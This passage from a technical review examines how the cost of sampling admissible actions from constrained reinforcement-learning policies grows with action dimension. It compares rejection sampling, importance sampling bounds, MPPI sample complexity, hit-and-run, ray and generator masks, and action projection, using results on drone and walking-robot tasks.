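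| Location | Prior | Rejection | Earlier method | CriticSMC | CriticSMC, one particle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging lanes, Germany | 2.52% | 1.76% | 2.19% | 1.03% | 1.38% |
| Intersection, US | 0.87% | 0.22% | 0.35% | 0.09% | 0.29% |
| Roundabout, US | 0.58% | 0.13% | 0.17% | 0.07% | 0.18% |
| Roundabout, Germany | 0.58% | 0.22% | 0.34% | 0.08% | 0.23% |

CriticSMC had the lowest collision rate at all four locations, but rejection sampling with five trials also had a lower rate than the earlier method at each one. Rejection sampling stayed closer to human driving than CriticSMC or the earlier method did. Its average displacement error, the distance between predicted and recorded paths, was 0.38 across the four locations, about the same as the prior's 0.39, compared with 0.42 for CriticSMC and 0.50 for the earlier method. A designer who wants realistic traffic and can tolerate a few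 more collisions might reasonably prefer rejection sampling.

Lioutas and colleagues also compared two critics at the merging location, using one particle. Their own critic averages over what the policy would do next, whereas ordinary Q-learning assumes that the best available action will follow. Switching to an ordinary Q-learning critic raised the collision rate from 1.38% to 1.91% and the displacement error from 0.37 to 1.04, and it made the paths much less varied.

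The other cars in these tests replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the simulated car. The dynamics were also known and deterministic, so the tests did not expose the method to optimism bias. The actions had only two dimensions, acceleration and steering, and 128 candidates cover that space fairly densely. For actions with many dimensions, Lioutas and colleagues suggest learning a better proposal than the prior.

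## Why does the cost grow with the number of action dimensions?

When an action consists only of a car's acceleration and steering, 128 candidate actions leave few gaps in the action space. With ten commands, there are 1,024 ways to set each command above or below the middle of its range, so 128 candidates miss at least 896 of these combinations. Whether this matters depends on how the admissible actions are spread among the combinations.

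### A ball inside a box

Suppose a robot has *d* commands between −1 and 1, and their squares may add up to at most 1. The admissible set is then a ball of radius 1 inside a box with sides of length 2. If the policy draws commands uniformly from the box, the admissible mass is the ball's share of the box's volume:

$$Z = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{2^d\;\Gamma(d/2+1)}.$$

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions. For an even number of commands, Γ(*d*/2 + 1) is (*d*/2)!, so six commands give π³/(64 × 6), or about 8.1%.

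| Commands | Z | Mean number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 31% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 8.1% | 12 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 400 |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 40 million |

At 10 microseconds per draw, a robot with 20 commands would need almost seven minutes to find one admissible action.

The square of a uniform command is 1/3 on average, so the squares of *d* commands add up to about *d*/3. This is 0.67 for two commands, which is within the limit, but 6.7 for 20 commands, so a draw of 20 passes only if nearly all the commands are small. Going from *d* to *d* + 2 commands multiplies Z by π/(2*d* + 4). This factor shrinks from 0.39 at *d* = 2 to 0.08 at *d* = 18, so Z falls faster than exponentially.

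Part of this decline occurs because the limit stays at 1 as the number of commands, *d*, grows. If the limit is *d*/4 instead, about 10% of draws pass with 20 commands and 0.2% with 100. If it is *d*/2, more than 99% pass with 20 commands, and the share rises as *d* grows. Whether the share rises or falls with *d* depends on whether the limit is above or below the typical total of *d*/3.

Of the robots used to test ARAM, Reacher has two torques and Ant has eight. Only 4% of uniform draws pass Reacher's torque limit, while about 22% pass Ant's if its torques, like Reacher's, range from −1 to 1. The robot with more dimensions therefore has the easier constraint.

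### How many samples importance sampling needs

Importance sampling avoids the wait by fixing the number of candidates in advance, but this number may be too small. Chatterjee and Diaconis express the number it needs through the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target *p* from the proposal *g*,

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g) = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log\frac{p(a)}{g(a)}\right].$$

By their theorem, about *e*ᴸ samples are necessary and sufficient if the log ratio inside the brackets is usually close to its average *L* when actions are drawn from the target.

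More precisely, suppose the program draws *e*ᴸ⁺ᵗ samples to estimate the average of a quantity φ, with *t* ≥ 0. The expected error is then at most

$$\|\varphi\|\left(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\mathbb{P}_p\!\left(\log\tfrac{p}{g} > L + \tfrac{t}{2}\right)}\right),$$

where ‖φ‖ is the root mean square of φ under the target. The error becomes small as *t* grows, as long as the log ratio rarely exceeds its average by much.

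With only *e*ᴸ⁻ᵗ samples, the method fails even on a trivial task. The average importance weight should be 1, but the probability that the estimate reaches 1 − δ is at most

$$e^{-t/2} + \frac{\mathbb{P}_p\!\left(\log\tfrac{p}{g} \le L - \tfrac{t}{2}\right)}{1-\delta}.$$

These bounds apply to weights with a known normalising constant. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar theorem for self-normalised weights.

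The truncated policy meets the condition perfectly. Its density is π/Z for every admissible action, so the log ratio is always −log Z and doesn't vary at all. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_C\,\|\,\pi) = -\log Z, \qquad e^{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{Z}.$$

The required number of candidates is 1/Z, which is also the mean number of draws in rejection sampling. For the single command with a limit three standard deviations away, Z is 0.00135, the divergence is 6.6 and the required number is 741. With only seven candidates, there is a 99% chance that none passes and every weight is zero.

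*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) gives an intuitive reason why the required sample size grows exponentially with the divergence between target and proposal. The divergence of *N* normalised weights from equal weights is at most log *N*, which occurs when one sample has all the weight. So *N* samples cannot represent a target whose divergence from the proposal is much larger than log *N*. The paper uses this to derive a lower bound on the sample size without assuming that the log ratio stays close to its average.

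### Finding admissible actions and finding good ones

A target that also favours valuable actions is further from the policy. For any admissible action, the log ratio splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p}{\pi} = \log\frac{\pi_C}{\pi} + \log\frac{p}{\pi_C}.$$

Averaging over the target gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi) = -\log Z + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_C),$$

so the number of samples is roughly

$$\frac{1}{Z}\times e^{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_C)}.$$

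Finding an admissible action takes 1/Z samples on average, and the exponential is the factor by which that number grows when the action must also be valuable. If the six drone commands in the earlier example are typical of the policy, 1/Z is 1.5 and the exponential is about 1.3, so the total is only about two samples.

Favouring higher-value actions can require many samples even if every action is admissible. Suppose a policy chooses between two manoeuvres with equal probability at each decision, while the target chooses the better one 75% of the time. The number of better choices then follows a binomial distribution, a case that Chatterjee and Diaconis work out. The divergence is 0.131 per decision, so the formula gives about 690 samples for 50 decisions and 480,000 for 100.

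These numbers are rough. For 50 decisions, the standard deviation of the log ratio is 3.4, so the theorem gives the sample size only to within a factor of about 30 either way. Choosing the sample size from the variance of the weights, as many programmers do, would give 70,000 instead of 690. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider such sample sizes unnecessarily large. For a pure indicator, both approaches give 1/Z.

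### When more dimensions cost nothing

The number of action dimensions affects the required sample size only by changing the divergence, since neither formula for the sample size contains the number of dimensions. Adding dimensions can also leave the divergence unchanged.

A single linear limit might require a drone's four motor commands to add up to at least some value. If the policy is Gaussian, the sum is also Gaussian, so Z depends only on how many standard deviations the average sum is above or below the limit. If the average is two standard deviations below the limit, Z is 2.3% and the mean number of draws is 44, regardless of the number of motors.

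Adding motors can change that distance, however. Suppose each command has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the sum of *d* commands has a standard deviation of 0.3√*d*. Two rules then have opposite effects:

| Commands | Z if the sum must be at least 0.6 | Z if the average must be at least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 4 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 9 | 25% | 0.13% |
| 16 | 31% | 0.003% |

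With more motors, a fixed total is easier to reach because each motor has to contribute less, but a fixed average is harder to reach because random deviations in many commands tend to cancel.

### When the cost is avoidable

If each command stays within its own limit with probability 0.9, independently of the others, then all *d* commands do so with probability 0.9ᵈ, which is 0.5% for 50 commands. An agent that redraws all 50 commands after every failure needs 194 attempts on average, or 9,700 individual draws.

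The agent can instead keep the commands that pass and redraw only those that fail. Each command then takes 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 draws on average, so all 50 take about 56. The resulting action has exactly the same distribution as before, because the policy draws each command independently and the constraint applies to each one separately. The divergence is also the same, about 0.105 per command. It therefore predicts the number of draws needed when sampling complete actions from the policy, but a method that uses the structure of the constraint can need far fewer.

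The same approach works for groups of commands. Suppose a robot has two arms with ten commands each, and the squares of each arm's commands must sum to at most 1. Drawing all twenty commands together takes about 161,000 attempts, but drawing each arm's commands separately takes about 400 attempts per arm, or 800 in total, because the attempts for the two arms add instead of multiplying.

With a limit on the combined power of both arms, the agent could no longer decide whether one arm's commands are acceptable without knowing the other's. The computation required therefore tends to grow exponentially with the number of action dimensions when a constraint applies jointly to many commands and the policy's typical samples violate it.

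### Intrinsic dimension

Sanz-Alonso and Wang discuss this question for statistical models, where the proposal represents a researcher's beliefs before seeing the data and the target represents the updated beliefs. Early studies found that the largest weight approaches 1 unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters. But a model with millions of parameters may have a much lower intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data noticeably change the beliefs. This can happen because some parameters hardly matter, others are already well known, or the data contain only a few independent measurements.

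An action direction matters only if the indicator or the value changes the distribution along it. If a walking robot has 20 joint commands and the only rule concerns one ankle, the other 19 commands add nothing to −log Z. They may still affect the second part of the divergence if the robot's value estimate depends on them.

A long sequence can also need few samples if the proposal resembles the target. In another example, Chatterjee and Diaconis sample paths between opposite corners of a square grid, moving only up or right. The target gives every path the same probability. The proposal tosses a coin at each step until the path reaches the far edge, after which only one route remains. On a 100 × 100 grid, each path has 200 steps and there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ paths, but *e*ᴸ is only about 4. The required number of samples grows with the square root of the grid's side length.

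In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) find something similar for rare events. Their introductory example simulates a system with two variables and random disturbances over 2,000 time steps, using 4,000 random numbers per simulation. The event occurs if a combination of the two variables exceeds a threshold at the end. Its probability is 0.12% at one noise level but 5 × 10⁻²⁰³ with a hundredth of that noise, so ordinary sampling would in practice never produce it.

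The standard remedy is to centre the proposal on the most likely set of disturbances that causes the event. Li and colleagues show that the relative error then grows only as ε^(−1/4), where ε is the noise strength. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of this error, so it rises about tenfold when the noise falls by a factor of 100. They also construct a proposal that follows the shape of the event's boundary. Its relative error shrinks as the event becomes rarer, so a bounded number of samples is enough.

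The ideal distribution in this problem is the original one restricted to the event, so it has the same form as a truncated policy. The same idea could therefore help a drone, but its requirements are demanding. The program needs gradients of the simulation, a smooth boundary and a single point that dominates the event. The last requirement fails when a drone can pass an obstacle equally well on either side.

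### Plans have many more dimensions

A plan contains every command at every step, so its dimension is the number of commands per step times the number of steps. A plan for four motors over 50 steps has 200 dimensions.

Suppose each step is admissible with probability 0.9 in every state. Only 0.5% of complete 50-step plans pass, but filtering each step produces an admissible plan in 56 draws on average. The product of Z is the weight that turns filtered paths into conditioned ones. Here it is the same for every path, so the filtered and conditioned distributions are identical, and the cost of filtering grows only linearly with the horizon.

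This weighting requires more samples when Z varies. If Z is independently 1 or 0.8 with equal probability at each step of the filtered path, the weights reduce the effective sample size by a factor of 1.8 over 50 steps. If Z is 1 or 0.1, the factor is about 10¹¹. A few narrow gaps have little effect, but a long route with many of them makes the weights extremely uneven.

Differences in cost have a similar effect in MPPI, the planner that averages noisy plans. Ito, Honda and Wasa (2026), in *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, analyse systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. With many samples, the fraction of them that effectively counts is at most

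$$\prod_{i=1}^{d}\sqrt{1-\kappa_i^2},$$

with one factor for each of the plan's *d* directions. The number κᵢ is the fraction of the gap between the old plan and the best plan that one update closes in direction *i*. It rises with the exploration noise and with how sharply the cost changes in that direction.

For four motors and 20 steps, *d* is 80. If each update closes half the gap in every direction, the effective sample size is at most 1/100,000 of the samples drawn. If each update closes a tenth of the gap, the limit is 67%. The limit depends strongly on the size of the update.

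Reducing the noise does not always help. Ito and colleagues prove that, even with infinitely many samples, a controller with too little noise mostly repeats its old plan and fails to stabilise a system that is unstable on its own. They also show that computing some directions directly, instead of sampling them, removes those directions' factors from the product, which confirms that only the sampled directions contribute to this loss.

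### A sufficient number of rollouts

For more general costs, Fiedler and Borghi (2026), in *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, prove how many rollouts are enough to bring MPPI close to the best plan. They assume that there is one best plan, that the cost curves upwards around it and that all distant plans are clearly worse. If the noise has the same standard deviation σ in every direction and the temperature τ is low enough, a sufficient number per update is

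$$N \ge \frac{12K}{\delta}\left(1+\frac{M\sigma^2}{\tau}\right)^{d/2} e^{r^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

*K* is the number of updates, δ the accepted probability of failure, *M* an upper limit on the curvature of the cost near the best plan, and *r* the greatest distance from that plan at which the search may start. The middle factor depends on the dimension *d*; if *M*σ²/τ is 3, it equals 2ᵈ, or about 10²⁴ for 80 dimensions. The last factor depends only on distance.

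A higher temperature leaves the average further from the best plan, so greater accuracy requires a lower temperature and more samples. The temperature must fall in proportion to ε² to reach a small error ε, so the bound on the number of samples grows as ε⁻ᵈ, and halving the error multiplies the bound by 2ᵈ.

This number is sufficient, but it may be far more than necessary. *Sampling Complexity of Path Integral Methods for Trajectory Optimization* (Yoon, Tao and colleagues, 2022) mentions a ground vehicle whose controller simulated 2,500 rollouts of 150 steps, 60 times a second. Such a plan has at least 150 dimensions. A controller that replans so often doesn't need to find the exact optimum each time, and it starts from the previous plan, which was already good.

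### The same dimension with very different costs

Yoon and colleagues derive their own bound, in which the dimension doesn't appear. The number of rollouts that guarantees a given accuracy depends on

$$e^{\,2\,\mathbb{E}[S]/\tau},$$

where *S* is the cost of a random rollout. They apply the bound to a simple model of a drone that flies in two dimensions and has two acceleration commands. They vary only how its velocity changes from one step to the next when it receives no command:

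| Velocity after each step | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | 18,444 | 18,444 | 18,444 |
| Falls by 10% | 22,203 | 148,140 | 1,058,089 |
| Stays the same | 1.9 × 10⁹ | 5.4 × 10³⁷ | 2.4 × 10¹²⁸ |

All plans in a column have the same dimension, from 100 in the first column to 300 in the last. Yet for 200 dimensions, the sufficient number ranges from 18,444 to 5.4 × 10³⁷. When velocity grew by 10% per step, the result was too large for the computer to represent.

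The average weight explains the difference. When velocity halves at each step, random commands have little lasting effect, and the average weight at 50 steps is about 0.91, so all the rollouts count almost equally. When velocity doesn't decay, random commands push the drone further and further off course, and the average weight is about 0.005 at 50 steps and 10⁻¹⁷ at 100. These two values are smaller than the error the calculation allows in the average weight, which violates an assumption of the theorem. A valid guarantee would need a smaller allowed error.

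For unstable linear systems, Yoon and colleagues show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the horizon. Their bound contains the exponential of that cost, so the bound grows doubly exponentially. They conclude that a feedback controller that stabilises each rollout can greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

### Does the cost grow only logarithmically?

Patil (2025) concludes in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, the required number of samples depends only logarithmically on the number of control inputs, *m*. This seems to contradict the idea that the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions.

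Writing *w̄* for the average weight in the sample and *û* for the largest component of the computed command, ignoring signs, we can simplify the bound to

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\,\bar w^{\,2}}\left(\sqrt{2\sigma^2\log\frac{2m}{\delta}} + (\varepsilon+\hat u)\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\frac{2}{\delta}}\right)^{2}.$$

Here ε is the allowed error in the command, σ² is the largest noise variance, and δ is the accepted probability of failure for each of two estimates. The logarithm of *m* appears because the estimate must be accurate for all *m* commands at once. With δ = 0.05, doubling the number of commands from four to eight raises the bound by at most 14% if everything else, including *w̄*, stays the same.

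But *w̄* usually doesn't stay the same. Patil derives a formula for the expected weight, and it contains a factor

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s}}$$

for every control direction at every step. The number *s* measures how strongly noise in that direction affects the cost, relative to the temperature. With four commands, 20 steps and *s* = 1 throughout, these factors multiply to 2⁻⁴⁰. The bound divides by the square of the average weight, so it grows by a factor of 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴. One more command with the same influence would multiply it by another million.

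The logarithmic result therefore holds for a fixed average weight, but it does not remove the exponential growth. The average weight stays nearly constant only if the additional commands hardly affect the value of the cost function, which is again a case of low intrinsic dimension. For a hard constraint without value weights, the average weight is the admissible mass, which in the ball example falls from 79% with two commands to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ with 20. Patil's simulation has a single control input, so it doesn't test how the number of samples needed depends on the number of inputs.

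Sampling has an advantage over grids when the system has many state variables. The size of a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, whereas simulating one more variable usually makes each rollout only slightly slower. Claims that path integral methods avoid the curse of dimensionality are therefore more convincing for state dimensions than for action dimensions.

### Calculating the admissible mass

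An agent that learns with the exact density of the truncated policy also needs Z. The direct way to compute this integral is to divide the range of each command into small intervals and check one action in every cell of the resulting grid. With 20 intervals per command, the grid has 20ᵈ cells. For the ball example, random draws need far fewer checks to estimate Z with a relative error of 10%:

| Commands | Cells in the grid | Random draws |
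|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 27 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 220 |
| 6 | 64 million | 1,100 |
| 10 | 10¹³ | 40,000 |
| 20 | 10²⁶ | 4 billion |

Checking the grid for ten commands would take more than three years at 10 microseconds per check, and the agent needs a new value of Z in each state. Random draws take 0.4 seconds for ten commands, but 11 hours for 20.

Bounding the admissible set with boxes, as Stolz and colleagues do, takes much less computation but becomes less accurate as the number of commands grows. For the ball with ten commands, the largest box inside it fills 0.001% of the total volume, while the smallest box around it fills all of it. Their weighted combination of the two gives 0.1%, compared with the true value of 0.25%. With 20 commands, the combined estimate is about 39 times too high. They tested its accuracy with up to six commands.

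Z remains easy to calculate in any number of dimensions if each command is drawn independently and has its own limits. For a Gaussian policy with a single linear limit, Z is a single area under a bell curve.

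## Which methods still work when there are many action dimensions?

Rejection sampling uses only a check of whether an action is admissible, so it has to find admissible actions by trial and error. Information about the shape of C(*s*), such as where a straight line leaves the set or where the set's centre lies, allows better methods. Hit-and-run uses such information to sample from the truncated policy even when Z is tiny. Other methods move every draw into the set, so they need only one draw in any number of dimensions, but the resulting actions no longer follow the truncated policy.

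### A random walk inside the set

Hit-and-run starts at an admissible action and repeats three steps:

1. Choose a direction at random.
2. Find the two points where the line through the current action in this direction meets the boundary of C(*s*).
3. Draw the next action from the policy restricted to the segment between these points.

A Gaussian policy restricted to a line is also Gaussian, so the third step draws from a single truncated Gaussian and never fails.

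For the two motors whose commands must add up to at least zero, consider a policy centred on zero with σ = 0.3. If the walk is at (0.2, 0.1) and the random direction is (0.6, −0.8), moving a distance *t* changes the commands to 0.2 + 0.6*t* and 0.1 − 0.8*t*. Going forwards, the first limit reached is the first command's maximum of 1, at *t* = 1.33. Going backwards, it is the second command's maximum of 1, at *t* = −1.125. The program draws *t* between these limits from a bell curve centred on −0.04 with σ = 0.3. If it draws 0.3, the walk moves to (0.38, −0.14).

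After enough steps, the position hardly depends on the starting point and follows the truncated policy closely. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz and colleagues take *d*³ steps for *d* commands and execute the action where the walk ends. For the ball inside a box, with uniform draws, the two methods compare as follows:

| Commands | Mean draws by rejection | Hit-and-run steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 8 |
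| 4 | 3.2 | 64 |
| 6 | 12 | 216 |
| 10 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 40 million | 8,000 |

With 12 or more commands, the walk needs fewer steps than rejection needs draws, but it can still be too slow. If each step takes 10 microseconds, the walk takes 80 milliseconds for 20 commands, while a drone that makes 50 decisions a second has only 20 milliseconds for each one.

The cubic growth holds for well-conditioned convex sets. Stolz and colleagues call a set well-conditioned if the radius of the smallest ball containing it, divided by the radius of the largest ball inside it, grows no faster than √*d*. This ratio is 1 for a ball and √*d* for a cube. But if two motors' commands may differ by at most 0.01, the admissible set is a strip about 2.8 long and 0.014 wide, and the ratio is about 200. From the middle of the strip, most directions reach the edge within 0.02, so the walk takes a very long time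 to cross it from end to end. Rescaling the coordinates to make the set rounder can fix this.

The bound also leaves out a constant factor, so taking *d*³ steps is a rule of thumb. Convexity matters because a line could otherwise leave the set and enter it again. If C(*s*) consists of several separate convex pieces, the program can first choose a piece with probability proportional to its share of the admissible probability, then walk inside it.

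### Trying rejection first

The hybrid sampler starts the walk only after 100 draws from the policy have failed. To time it, Stolz and colleagues cut a box with random planes to make 1,000 convex sets for each number of action dimensions from two to six. They paired each set with a random Gaussian policy and averaged the time over ten draws.

Hit-and-run alone had by far the highest median time, but its times varied little. The hybrid avoided rejection sampling's extreme delays and also had a lower median time in the lower dimensions. These results support using the hybrid for up to six commands. They do not show how quickly rejection sampling slows as commands are added, because Stolz and colleagues generated the cases to have a balanced range of admissible masses.

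The hybrid needs the walk when all 100 draws fail, which happens in 0.6% of decisions if Z is 5%, in 37% if Z is 1%, and in 90% if Z is 0.1%. Training can therefore be slow if the policy often puts most of its probability outside the set. Accepted draws follow the truncated policy exactly, while the walk's result follows it only approximately.

### Shrinking the whole action space

The ray mask moves every action towards the centre *c* of the admissible set, along the straight line between them:

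$$a' = c + \frac{\lambda_{C}(a)}{\lambda_{A}(a)}\,(a-c).$$

Here λ_C is the distance from the centre to the edge of the admissible set in the direction of *a*, and λ_A is the distance to the edge of the full action space in the same direction. An action halfway to the edge of the full action space is mapped to the point halfway to the edge of the admissible set.

Suppose an action consists of two commands between −1 and 1, and is admissible only if their squares add up to at most 1. In the direction of (0.8, 0.8), the outer edge, set by the command limits, is 1.41 from the centre, and the inner edge, set by the limit on the squares, is 1 from it. The mask therefore multiplies both commands by 1/1.41, or about 0.71, which gives (0.57, 0.57). It also moves (0.5, 0.5) to (0.35, 0.35), although (0.5, 0.5) was already admissible.

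With 20 commands, the mask still needs only one draw, while rejection needs 40 million. However, the mask changes the distribution of actions. With two commands, if the draws are uniform over the square, the masked actions are twice as dense along the diagonals of the disc as along its axes, whereas the truncated policy would be uniform over the disc.

Learning becomes simpler because different actions inside the box always map to different admissible actions. The mapping changes the density by a factor that depends on the admissible set but not on the policy's parameters, so the factor disappears from the score. The agent can use the ordinary score of the action it drew, without the gradient of log Z.

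The mask requires a convex set with a known centre and a way to find the set's boundary. For a ball, a short formula gives the boundary. For the sets that Stolz and colleagues used, the program finds it by solving a small linear optimisation problem. The mask's input must also lie inside the full action space. A Gaussian policy can produce commands outside that space, so the program must clip or squash them first.

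*Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that set the parameters of an optimising controller. Its exact mapping covers every feasible parameter setting and no others.

### Building an action from generators

A zonotope is a convex shape made by adding up line segments. It consists of all points

$$a = c + G\beta, \qquad -1 \le \beta_i \le 1,$$

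where *c* is the centre and each column of the matrix *G*, called a generator, gives the direction and half-length of one segment. Two generators at right angles make a rectangle, and three generators in a plane usually make a hexagon. A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre.

With the generator mask, the policy chooses the numbers β and the program multiplies them by *G*. For two motors with *c* = (0, 0) and the generators (0.3, 0.3), (0.2, −0.2) and (0.1, 0), the policy output β = (1, −0.5, 0) gives the commands (0.2, 0.4). This takes one matrix multiplication, and the result is admissible whenever every β lies between −1 and 1. A Gaussian policy occasionally outputs values outside this range, which the program has to clip, as with the ray mask.

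Different outputs can produce the same action. In the example, β = (0.9, −0.65, 0.6) also gives (0.2, 0.4), so the density of one output is not the density of the action. Stolz and colleagues use the fact that a linear map turns one Gaussian into another. If β has mean μ and covariance Σ, the action has mean *c* + *G*μ and covariance *G*Σ*G*ᵀ, and there is a formula for its score, though it ignores the effect of clipping.

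The number of generators must stay the same in all states because it sets the size of the policy's output. A rounder shape needs more generators, so the policy must learn to output more numbers than the robot has commands.

### The four tasks of *Excluding the Irrelevant*

Stolz and colleagues compared both masks with the truncated policy, using PPO and ten training runs per method and task:

- Seeker is a version of Seeker-2D with a single round obstacle.
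- 2D Quadrotor is the earlier task of holding a simplified drone steady with two commands. Admissible actions keep it inside a control invariant set.
- The 3D Quadrotor task has the same aim but four commands.
- Walker2D is the walking robot with the battery limit, which applies to its six joint commands together.

The baseline was ordinary PPO without a mask. A second comparison, replacement, executed a uniformly random admissible action whenever the policy proposed a forbidden one. The average returns after training were as follows, with higher numbers better:

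| Task | Admissible share | Baseline | Replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Truncated policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
| 2D Quadrotor | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 3D Quadrotor | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walker2D | 8% | 1.2 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | not run |

All three ways of restricting the policy clearly beat the baseline. On the quadrotors, they performed about equally well, and so did replacement. In Seeker, the standard deviations were around 20, which is large compared with some of the differences between methods.

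Stolz and colleagues suggest, based on the first three tasks, that masking beats replacement when the admissible share of the action space is not too small. Walker2D doesn't fit this pattern, because it has the smallest share and both masks still did far better than replacement.

The Walker2D baseline failed because every forbidden action ended the episode, and more than 92% of uniformly random actions are forbidden. Without the power limit, PPO reached a return of 2,178, but only 0.05% of its actions would have stayed within the limit. With the ray mask, every action stayed within the limit, and PPO still achieved about 89% of that return.

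The ray mask's lead over the generator mask on Walker2D is less certain than it looks from the averages, with standard deviations of 993 and 703. Stolz and colleagues suspect that the 36 generators they used to approximate the ball made learning harder. In early trials with 12, the generator mask did better relative to the ray mask than it did with 36. The geometry may also make learning harder. If the generators point evenly in all directions and the policy chooses each β uniformly at random, the contributions mostly cancel, so a typical action has about 30% of the permitted size, compared with 87% for uniform draws from the ball. The policy has to coordinate dozens of outputs to use the full power.

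### Why the truncated policy was so slow

The average training times, in hours, were:

| Task | Baseline | Replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Truncated policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 1.62 |
| 2D Quadrotor | 1.05 | 2.78 | 3.14 | 2.53 | 4.08 |
| 3D Quadrotor | 0.49 | 1.77 | 2.03 | 1.53 | 3.13 |
| Walker2D | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.56 | about 60 |

On Walker2D, the truncated policy was about 170 times slower than the baseline, so Stolz and colleagues left it out. The generator mask took 1.6 times as long as the baseline and the ray mask 2.7 times. These factors are low partly because the power limit is fixed. In Seeker, where the program had to compute a new admissible set at every step, even the generator mask took about 15 times as long as the baseline.

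Stolz and colleagues attribute the 170-fold slowdown to hit-and-run, whose number of steps grows with the cube of the number of action dimensions, but this can explain only part of it. Going from the 3D Quadrotor's four dimensions to Walker2D's six raises the number of steps from 64 to 216, a factor of 3.4, while the extra time compared with the generator mask rose from 1.6 hours to about 59, a factor of about 37. The shape of the set probably matters too, because the program solves a linear problem to find each boundary point, and Walker2D's set had 36 generators while the 3D Quadrotor's had four.

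Each of those four generators affects only one command, so the 3D Quadrotor's set is a box. A program can sample from a Gaussian truncated to a box one command at a time, without a random walk. So these experiments trained the truncated policy on coupled commands only when there were two action dimensions.

Rejection sampling would probably have been much faster on Walker2D. About 8% of uniform draws pass, so it would need 12 draws on average instead of 216 steps. For a Gaussian policy centred on zero, about 1.4% of draws pass if σ is 1, and more than 90% if σ is 0.3, so the hybrid sampler would rarely need the walk once the policy had narrowed. This is an inference, because Stolz and colleagues did not test the hybrid on Walker2D, and their later training tasks had at most three commands.

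Apart from the question of speed, these experiments left the gradient of log Z out of the truncated policy's score, which put it at a disadvantage. Its returns are therefore weak evidence of how well it would learn with the correct score.

### Projection and the missing gradient

For one linear limit, projecting a forbidden action onto the admissible set takes a few arithmetic operations in any number of dimensions. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, made use of this. They trained a neural network on 1,000 episodes of random actions to predict how each command changes a measured safety quantity, such as the distance to a wall. If the quantity is now *q*, its limit is *b* and the predicted effects are the vector *g*, the executed action is

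$$a' = a - \lambda g, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{g\cdot a + q - b}{g\cdot g}\right).$$

Suppose a drone's four motor commands must sum to at least zero, so *g* = (−1, −1, −1, −1) and *q* = *b* = 0. If the policy proposes −0.3 for every motor, λ is 1.2/4 = 0.3 and all four commands are corrected to zero. The formula is correct only if at most one limit affects the action at a time. If several do, finding the corrected action requires solving a quadratic program.

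Dalal and colleagues reported no violations during training in simulated tasks where an object had to stay inside a bounded region. They set the limits slightly inside the true boundary to allow for the object's inertia. The safety of each action still depends on the learned prediction, so the method provides weaker assurance than a guarantee from known dynamics.

Proposals of −0.3 and −0.5 on all motors both become zero. They produce the same reward, so the agent can't learn from the reward which proposal was closer to the limit. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). If the learning algorithm differentiates through the projection, the gradient is exactly zero in the direction that changes all four motors equally, which is called the zero-gradient problem.

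Projecting an action onto one flat limit removes one of the four directions in which the agent can learn, and it can still learn from differences between the motors. Where several limits meet at a corner, the agent loses one direction for each limit. If all 20 of a robot's commands are beyond their separate limits, small changes to them don't change the projected action.

Projection also distorts the action distribution more as the number of dimensions grows. In the ball example with 20 uniform commands, only one draw in 40 million falls inside the ball. Projection moves all the others to the surface, so the robot almost always acts at its limit.

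Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training with projection. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, so the critic has to learn that actions such as −0.3 and −0.5 have the same value when both are projected to the same safe action. The second treats the filter as part of the policy and differentiates through it. They prove that the best achievable values are the same under mild assumptions, but this aliasing of actions does more harm in the second approach. The first is usually improved by adding a penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed and executed actions. With a similar penalty in its training objective, the second approach matched or outperformed the penalized first approach in a range of tasks.

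Gradients through the filter matter most when the simulator is differentiable, since the program can then compute how a change in the action would change the reward. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) adapts both projection and the ray mask to this kind of training. In three control tasks, the safeguarded agents learned at least as efficiently as agents trained without safeguards, and their final performance was at least as good.

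### Learning a map into the set

A normalizing flow can handle admissible sets that have no convenient centre or generators. It is a neural network that turns samples from a simple distribution into samples from a more complicated one. Each step is invertible, so the program can compute the density of every sample. The policy chooses the flow's input, called a latent action, and the flow converts it into an action that is usually admissible.

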